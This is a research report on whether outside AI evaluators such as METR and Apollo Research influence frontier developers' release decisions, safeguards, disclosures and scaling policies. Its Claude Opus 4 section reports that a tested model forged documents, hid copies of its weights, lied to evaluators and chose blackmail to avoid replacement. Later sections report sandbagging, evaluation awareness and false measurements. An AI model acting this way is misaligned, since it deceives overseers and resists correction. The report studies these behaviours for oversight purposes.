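# Whether independent AI evaluation organizations change frontier developers' decisions

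## What independent evaluators do and how their influence can be shown

Independent AI evaluators are organizations that test advanced AI models, or check claims about their risks, from outside the companies that build them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer usually decides whether an outsider may examine a model before release, how closely, and for how long. This access is voluntary, so the developer can also withdraw it.

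Evaluators look for abilities and tendencies that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or a habit of deceiving the people in charge. But finding a problem doesn't necessarily change a developer's decision. The developer may already know about the problem, may have released the model before the finding arrives, or may read the report and carry on.

### METR and Apollo Research

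METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate nonprofit, and it took its present name that December. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its early work measured what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. It now also studies whether agents take actions that no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out twelve in partnership with developers. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no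 company involvement.

METR's funding comes from donations by the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. It does accept large amounts of free access to developers' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that withdrew this access would therefore hinder METR's other work as well as its evaluations.

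Apollo Research, which started in 2023, focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a typical test, Apollo gives a model a goal that conflicts with what its operators want, and chances to switch off oversight, copy itself or alter data. It then asks the model what it did. Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists sixteen entries in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safety findings. Twelve concern OpenAI models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. One of the Anthropic entries, from February 2026, concerns Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

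Apollo's terms differ from METR's. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. METR is still a nonprofit, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised money from investors, kept some philanthropic support, and reserved board seats for "mission directors" independent of the company and its funders. It also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents.

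Evaluators depend on developers under either arrangement, because a paying client can hire someone else and a developer that gives free access can withdraw it. Critics' concerns about independence also go beyond money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and partly because METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. These complaints concern whether an evaluator would report a serious problem, not what a developer would do with the report.

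### A release in order, and four decisions

While training a model, the developer saves partly trained versions, called snapshots. Staff then begin to use the model inside the company. Testing follows this internal deployment or overlaps with it. The developer's own teams do most of the testing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm those teams' claims and supplement their expertise. Senior people at the developer then decide whether to release the model. The developer usually publishes the system card with the model, and the evaluator publishes its own report then or later.

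Evaluation does not always happen at a fixed point between development and deployment. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. Apollo Research has warned that developers may also use a system internally before they have fully assessed it, and learn what it can do from using it.

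An outsider might affect four separate decisions along this path:

- release timing: whether the model goes out on the planned date, later, or never;
- safeguards: the filters, further training or monitoring that the developer adds to lower the chance of harm;
- public disclosure: what the system card or other published documents tell the public about risk;
- internal deployment: which staff and which automated systems may use the model, with what permissions and under what monitoring.

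Independent evaluators can be expected to influence disclosure more often than launch timing, because adding a paragraph to a system card takes a developer almost no effort, while delaying a launch can be a major setback. Internal deployment is also hard to influence, because a test just before public release comes after the developer has decided to use the model internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company at intervals instead of one model at its launch. In autumn 2026, Apollo Research called for evaluators who work inside developers with the access of an employee, in posts listed on *Our blog*.

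### Access, and the right to publish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. Black-box access lets an evaluator ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access opens all of the internals. Deeper access mainly guards against false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous ability the model has.

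Evaluators' access to models varies widely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators got only the public access that any user has. The next level is access to an unreleased model. In 2023, METR had access to several early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, but could not train them further and never saw the final version before launch.

Evaluators can also be given access to the chain of thought that many recent models write before they answer, which may let them catch a model underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) calls reading the chain of thought a primary method for detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such awareness can make good behavior in a test poor evidence about behavior elsewhere. Companies can also share information that only they have. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes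 how OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions for GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews and governance records as well.

The closest arrangement so far dates from October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

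Evaluations can lose their value when evaluators have too little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

Access to a model also does not by itself give an evaluator the right to share what it finds. METR did its GPT-4 work under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. OpenAI has since published excerpts of its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign nondisclosure agreements and submit publications for OpenAI's written approval, and outputs of unreleased models count as confidential.

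Evaluators with more access have tended to have less freedom to show their evidence. Anthropic has a contractual right to redact non-public information from an evaluator's report. It used that right heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. By contrast, METR needed no permission to publish on DeepSeek, but had only the access available to the public.

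### A test for influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference an evaluator made compared with what the developer would have done without it. Nobody can run the same release twice, so a case has to rest on indirect evidence. Four questions do most of the work:

- Was the finding new to the developer?
- Did it arrive before the decision?
- Did the developer act on it?
- Does anyone document the link between the finding and the action?

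Timing is the strictest of these, since a finding that arrives after a decision cannot have changed it, although it may change the next one. Novelty is less strict. A developer's staff may already know of a problem and be losing the argument about it, and an outsider who reports the same problem can change the outcome, though that influence is very hard to prove.

The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025 shows how the test works. Anyone can download and modify these models, so before release OpenAI ran an experiment to see whether a malicious user could train them to be dangerously capable at biology or hacking. It asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticize the method over several weeks. OpenAI reports that their feedback changed the final procedure. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, and METR published its own summary in October 2025.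 The advice came in time, OpenAI acted on it, and both sides documented the link. But OpenAI does not credit the reviewers with moving the release date or adding a safeguard. The case therefore shows that they influenced the evidence behind a decision, but not whether they influenced the decision itself.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows why clear cases should be rare. The numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing. Take one evaluator and one planned release, and suppose that:

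- the evaluator gets access with probability 0.8;
- given access, it produces its finding in time with probability 0.5;
- given a timely finding, the finding is serious with probability 0.2;
- given a serious and timely finding, the developer acts with probability 0.5;
- given that the developer acts, it would not have acted anyway with probability 0.5.

Because each probability is conditional on the ones before it, they multiply:

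0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02

The evaluator changes two releases in a hundred. Different reforms raise different factors.

| Reform | Factor it raises | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.020 |
| A law that guarantees access | Access, from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.025 |
| Earlier access | Finding in time, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.036 |
| A decision right for the evaluator | Developer acts, from 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.040 |
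| All three | | 0.090 |

A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or stop a release. In practice, people inside the developer hold it. The law has the least effect here because access was already likely. A law that also set a minimum testing period would raise the timing factor as well. Deeper access could raise the 0.2 by exposing serious problems that shallow tests miss. The last factor falls as the developer's own testing improves, so an evaluator working with a very careful developer will seem to achieve little.

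The model leaves out interactions between its factors. A developer that lets evaluators in only because a law requires it may be less willing to act on what they find, so raising one factor could lower another. The model also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects outside testing may fix problems beforehand, and evaluators' findings don't include problems fixed this way.

Still, the arithmetic helps guard against reading too much into a short list of successes. If an evaluator is certain to get access, the chance that its evaluation changes a release is 0.025. Over sixteen evaluations, the number on Apollo's list, the chance of at least one changed release would be about a third if the outcomes were independent of one another.

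### Why the public record misleads in both directions

Counting published cases of influence will miss some real ones, because some influence leaves no public trace. A developer that fixes a flaw after an outsider's private warning need not tell anyone, and the outsider is often not allowed to. METR instructs its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Under its guidance, even confirming that METR lacks access to something can be a slip, because it reveals information. Staff also refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Developers' system cards sometimes omit the evaluators' names, as Brundage and colleagues found.

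Developers also have reasons to give outsiders more credit than they earned. OpenAI says it invites external testers partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. In its submission in the OECD pilot, OpenAI says that results from METR and Apollo informed its model review. That would be true whether the results had stopped a launch or only agreed with what OpenAI already believed. Evaluators benefit from such credit too. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* page includes praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

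Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Examples are a developer's dated admission that an outsider found what its own teams had missed, and an evaluator's disclaimer. METR, for instance, said of its best-known early work that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that there was no formal expectation that its tests would inform the decision to deploy them.

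## From the GPT-4 tests to responsible scaling policies

In early 2023 ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for "autonomous replication and adaptation", its term for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and deal with unfamiliar obstacles. An agent that could do all of this might spread like a computer worm, and with help from even a few people it might become impractical to shut down. The team published its account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), on 17 March, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

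Because ARC Evals had only earlier versions, the tests could show little about the model that OpenAI launched. OpenAI explained in the system card, in a passage METR later quoted, that the final version could take in more text at once and solved problems better, and that both changes were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would need to test the final version, and train it further, before anyone could judge these risks reliably, but it launched the model without waiting for this work. Anthropic reported in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that it had worked with ARC Evals and found a model similar to Claude 2 to be clearly below the level at which stronger safeguards would be needed.

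METR has since described both exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits, because of the nondisclosure agreement, its limited access and its lack of any formal role in deployment decisions. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description of the tests mentions a launch or safeguard that changed because of them.

Better access would not have fixed everything, because no frontier developer had yet published a framework stating which test results would be bad enough to stop a launch.

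### Deciding in advance what a result means

ARC Evals proposed to fill that gap with a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, which it described in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under an RSP, a developer names the capabilities that its current protections could not handle and the protections those capabilities would require. It tests its models for early signs of those capabilities, and it pauses if a model reaches them before the new protections are ready. It also gives outsiders some way to verify that it is following the policy, and to criticize it.

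ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies would win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because the policies would stop development only if there was evidence of danger. It conceded that the policies depend on accurate tests, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be too weak on their own and did not want them to replace regulation.

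Biological weapons show how the steps fit together. In ARC Evals' example, a developer whose model could help someone build such a weapon would need security strong enough to prevent theft before building the model, and reliable restrictions on its use before deploying it. Anthropic turned this into a procedure in the first version of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It borrowed the idea of graded levels from laboratory biosafety. Claude 2 was at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and a more dangerous model would need ASL-3 safeguards. The procedure ran as follows:

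1. A model reaches the ASL-3 limit if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic counts whatever the model could do after further training worth less than 1% of its original training cost, because a thief could cheaply train away its refusals.
2. Anthropic tests for the limit whenever "effective compute" (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements.
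3. If a test sounds the alarm, Anthropic continues training only with ASL-3 security in place. Otherwise it pauses and checks whether the test was too cautious. If the model has already passed the limit, it locks down access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
4. Before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company, world-class experts must spend many dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it, and fail. Anthropic must also run automated detection of misuse.

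Anthropic wanted its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger a warning at 10. A model that passes at just under 10 units is tested again at just under 40, which is still short of 60. This works only if the tests can predict the danger point, and they could not. In a log of changes to its policy (2026), Anthropic admits that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such thresholds confidently. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

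### Who wrote the rules, and who followed

When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework, although the policy took effect a week before ARC Evals published its general description. Anthropic also wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky similarly recalls developing and pitching the basic idea with METR in 2023. He later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

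METR's influence on Anthropic's written commitments is therefore well documented, but its most specific contribution did not last. ARC Evals had helped Anthropic design tests for a second ASL-3 threshold, which a model would reach by succeeding at half of a set of autonomous replication tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

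There is less evidence that METR influenced developers other than Anthropic. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both tie safeguards to capability thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic writes that its policy encouraged the other two companies to adopt broadly similar standards. That is a developer's judgment of its own influence, not of METR's. When ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that it was consulting with several parties, it pointed to statements by a California state senator, the UK's science secretary and Anthropic. A direct METR role at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is an inference from the order of events and how similar the documents are.

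Governments then promoted the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California, New York and the European Union have since built on this model in their laws.

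The twelve policies differ in substance. All of them describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine and for halting development in eight. Only seven aim to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which are much less severe than the catastrophes ARC Evals had in mind.

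### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

The best-documented case of a policy leading to stronger safeguards came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and used its ASL-3 measures for the first time. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that the company's internal tests had found the model better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model passed the limit but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action".

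Anthropic acted on doubt because of the October 2024 revision to its policy. The original policy required action only when a model set off a predefined alarm. The revision required staff to make the case that a model was far enough below the limit, and they couldn't do so for Claude Opus 4.

The most visible new safeguard was a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic also did more to detect jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and paid people to report them. To make its models harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems.

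Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to jailbreaks "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". He writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination, and a publicly declared goal gave busy teams a reason to cooperate. Staff had to build the classifiers into live products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters.

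Karnofsky helped invent the idea, so he has a stake in its reputation. But he made the claim while explaining why he wanted to replace much of the policy. He is unsure that resistance to jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from ordinary security work. His account is good evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic built, but nothing in it suggests that an outside finding was needed. Anthropic itself ran the tests that Lovely describes and made the decision.

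The safeguards had gaps. About a week before the release, Anthropic changed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Lovely also pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including its warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had dropped that promise by the release. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that Anthropic follows a defined process for changes. More than a year later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a larger gap revealed in Anthropic's own risk report: for 11 months, the classifiers had not covered exchanges with contractors.

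### What the revisions took away and added

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. These changes matter most for the pause commitment and for outside scrutiny:

| Version | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens an exception for cases where competitors lack equivalent safeguards; adds input from outside experts |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next safety level in advance |
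| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general pause commitment; adds regular risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and outside review in some cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose redactions in risk reports; lets several reviewers divide a report; limits who must see the full text |

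The pause commitment had been central to how Anthropic presented the policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

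The commitment always had an exception. ARC Evals' original design let a developer continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, provided that it openly declared its own work unsafe. Anthropic's first version let the company loosen its commitment only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose rapid AI development threatened catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes the latest change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors had none. It now starts from weaker ones and promises more only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

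Anthropic still promises, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all competitors at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. The company also keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

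Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its tests could not show whether biological risk was low or high, and this "zone of ambiguity" made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the security required at higher levels looked impossible for one company to build. Karnofsky adds that the old rules distorted judgment. Declaring that a model had passed the next limit would have triggered a pause or slowdown, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't believe they made unreasonable calls.

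The distortion argument is the most persuasive, because the flaw it describes would remain even if every company adopted the same policy. It is also awkward for Anthropic. If a rule penalizes a company for measuring honestly, that is a reason to have someone else do the measuring, and Anthropic has only partly done this.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to view the change more favorably, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They still think that dropping the commitment makes the release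 of an unacceptably risky model more likely.

The new outside review applies to risk reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months how dangerous it believes its models are and why it is going ahead. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report and may publish anything except confidential details, including complaints about the company. But Anthropic must commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research.

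Timing is a weakness here too, because a required review can arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. The outside reviewer gets it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust carry out theirs.

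The July 2026 update did little to change this balance. Anthropic must now disclose, at a high level, that it has redacted something, which it was already doing. It must share the complete report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who hold regular clearance. The update also revised the research-automation threshold, one of the conditions that trigger a mandatory review.

Anthropic has not waited for that trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. The non-binding goals have also led to some work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers almost three months early, though Anthropic both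 set that goal and judged whether it had been met.

### How much of this is METR's doing?

These policies are arguably the largest effect evaluators have had. A finding about one model has to reach the developer in time, and its effect may end with that release, whereas a policy is in place beforehand and applies to every later model. The rule behind Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which METR helped write, already existed when Anthropic's own tests produced a worrying result, so no outside evaluator had to find a problem or persuade the company in the week of a launch.

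Still, developers write these policies, interpret them, and can amend them. Anthropic's board approves each change after consulting the trust, and METR has no vote. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded partly by making the rules more flexible.

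Some people at the developers also wanted such policies. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), the month after his employer adopted one. Anthropic's first policy credits government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US alongside ARC Evals. If Anthropic's staff had written a similar policy without METR, even a year later, it would have been in force by September 2024, eight months before Claude Opus 4 was released. The model's safeguards could well have existed in that case, though they might have been less mature.

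Karnofsky's account is evidence that Anthropic's policy led to the classifiers, and Anthropic's acknowledgments are evidence that METR shaped the policy. The acknowledgments don't show whether Anthropic would have adopted a policy without METR. METR clearly deserves credit for the design of the first policy, and probably for how early it came. Its influence on the other eleven policies can only be inferred.

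## Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research's best-known advice was against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or inside Anthropic. Anthropic had hired Apollo to test the snapshot for scheming and sabotage before releasing the model in May 2025. Anthropic disclosed the advice in its *System Card* (2025), published when it released a later version of the model.

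### The scenarios and the findings

Apollo's scenarios put the model to work as an agent at a fictional company, where deceiving the people in charge would help it reach a goal. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published after the release, describes three levels of instruction:

- a strong nudge, in which Apollo told the model to achieve its goal in the long term and that nothing else mattered;
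- no nudge, in which Apollo merely stated a goal, such as promoting renewable energy worldwide;
- no goal, which Apollo used in one test of whether the model would answer questions badly on purpose to avoid losing an ability through retraining.

After a strong nudge, the early snapshot schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested until then, although Apollo had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a model given such a nudge has almost been told to scheme. More worryingly, the snapshot also schemed some of the time without a nudge in almost every test. When Apollo asked it about what it had done, it sometimes kept lying.

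In the most extreme transcript, the model, working for a fictional farming company, tried to protect a policy of better animal welfare. It forged a binding legal commitment in the name of regulators and shareholders, drafted a press release announcing the policy, and hid copies of what it took to be its weights. It also wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings if anyone removed them. The plan would probably have failed even in Apollo's simplified setting, partly because the model had set up one of the automatic tasks incorrectly.

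Apollo objected to how often the snapshot schemed and deceived when deception was useful, and wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough for its scheming to cause a catastrophe. No rule in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy supported the advice, because a high rate of deception did not by itself trigger any requirement. The policy required tests for weapons, cyberattack and autonomy capabilities, and Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in response to biological risk.

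### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It attributed most of the behavior to a defect it had not yet fixed. The snapshot was too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before any user talks to it. In Anthropic's simulations, early snapshots given such prompts tried to buy weapons-grade nuclear material and gave advice on terrorist attacks.

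While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, but Anthropic did not consider the omission the only cause, and fixing the problem took several different changes to training. The final model very rarely complied with such prompts. When it did, the tester had usually also written part of the model's answer.

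Anthropic also questioned how much Apollo's scenarios showed about real use. In most of the prompts, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". It never asked the model to act as an ordinary helpful assistant, and the companies in the scenarios had implausible names such as "SocialMedia Co." Even so, Anthropic called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning".

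### A release without a retest

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without Apollo test results for the final version. It relied on its own automated audits, which included similar scenarios, and believed the final model's behavior was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that this process would catch a misaligned model. Anthropic had tested many snapshots and adjusted its training in response, so a version that finally passed might have learned to avoid those particular failures, or to hide them. Nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to hold back some tests until the end and to get an assessment like Apollo's of the final version. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also called it a "strange choice" not to hire Apollo again.

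Anthropic employees answered nostalgebraist at length, but did not explain why Apollo had not tested the final model. They said the alignment assessment was never meant to be a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. One wrote that Claude Opus 4 was not aligned enough for an argument based mostly on alignment, and that the main argument would be that it could not cause a catastrophe. A co-author of the system card said that Anthropic kept working until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was "severe enough to be worth delaying the launch over". By that standard, Apollo's findings were unlikely to delay the launch, since Apollo had ruled out catastrophic harm.

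After the release, Apollo Research compared the released model with the early snapshot on seven tests. Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. Apollo found no significant change when the models were given a strong nudge; the released model did better on four tests and worse on three.

These results support Anthropic's account only in part. Without a nudge, the released model schemed less than the early version, but still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. If obedience to system prompts had caused most of the scheming, one might also expect the largest improvement where the prompts were most forceful, but that did not happen. One possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model to resist harmful instructions, while Apollo's strong nudges often used forceful wording for a harmless goal. In one of Anthropic's own tests, where the final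 model could only blackmail someone or accept being replaced, it chose blackmail 84% of the time, even when it had information that the new model shared its values.

### What the advice changed

Anthropic received the advice before the public release, early enough for it to influence the decision. The other criteria for influence are harder to meet.

Anthropic distinguishes snapshots from final release candidates, and it calls the version Apollo tested an early snapshot. Neither company describes it as a version Anthropic planned to release, so Apollo's advice against deploying it didn't conflict with any known plan for the public launch. It is less clear whether the advice affected internal deployment. Anthropic reviewed how people used some snapshots in internal and external pilots, but it has not said whether this was one of them, or whether anyone stopped using it on Apollo's advice.

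Anthropic's claim that it already knew about the behavior conveniently makes the outside warning look less necessary. But the claim is more credible because Anthropic had to admit an embarrassing mistake with a dataset to make it. Anthropic has not published dates that would show whether it began the repair before Apollo reported.

Anthropic came closest to linking evaluations to training in its later pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025). It explained that alignment evaluations had influenced Claude Opus 4's training at a high level, including how much harmlessness training it used and how strongly it emphasized sensitivity to system prompts. But Anthropic did not single out Apollo's evaluations. Apollo had also withheld the full details of its tests from Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the released model did better on them because Anthropic had trained it to pass.

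Apollo later came to doubt its advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot, which safety level applied or what safeguards Anthropic would add. It remained unsure whether it had been too cautious. It later described the advice as a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training before deploying the snapshot. It also published a more precise version of the advice, which warned that everyday users were likely to encounter deception. Anthropic did more safety training before the release, so in a sense it followed the advice. It would probably have done the same without Apollo, because its own tests had found the same defect.

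Apollo's clearest effect was on what Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic published the paid evaluator's advice against deployment in the document released with the model. Fortune (2025) reported the advice two days later, noting that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for delayed or missing safety reports. Anthropic could have described the defect without Apollo, but readers would not have known that an outsider considered it a reason not to deploy. There is no evidence that Apollo changed the release date or caused Anthropic to add a safeguard.

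### Apollo's later assessments

Apollo continued to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Meta in 2026. These are some of the main results from Apollo Research's list:

| Date | Model | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Deceptive in some scenarios; regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snapshot sometimes underperformed on purpose; strong evaluation awareness |
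| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Scheming broadly comparable to other recent models; unlikely to be able to cause catastrophe through it |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of sabotaging AI research, above human baselines |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than comparison models |

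According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3, but it sometimes gave auditors false measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. Apollo's short summaries mention no further advice against deployment, but they also omit the advice about Claude Opus 4, so Apollo may have given such advice again. Apollo has worked more closely with OpenAI in a joint study of training to reduce covert behavior.

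### When the model recognizes the test

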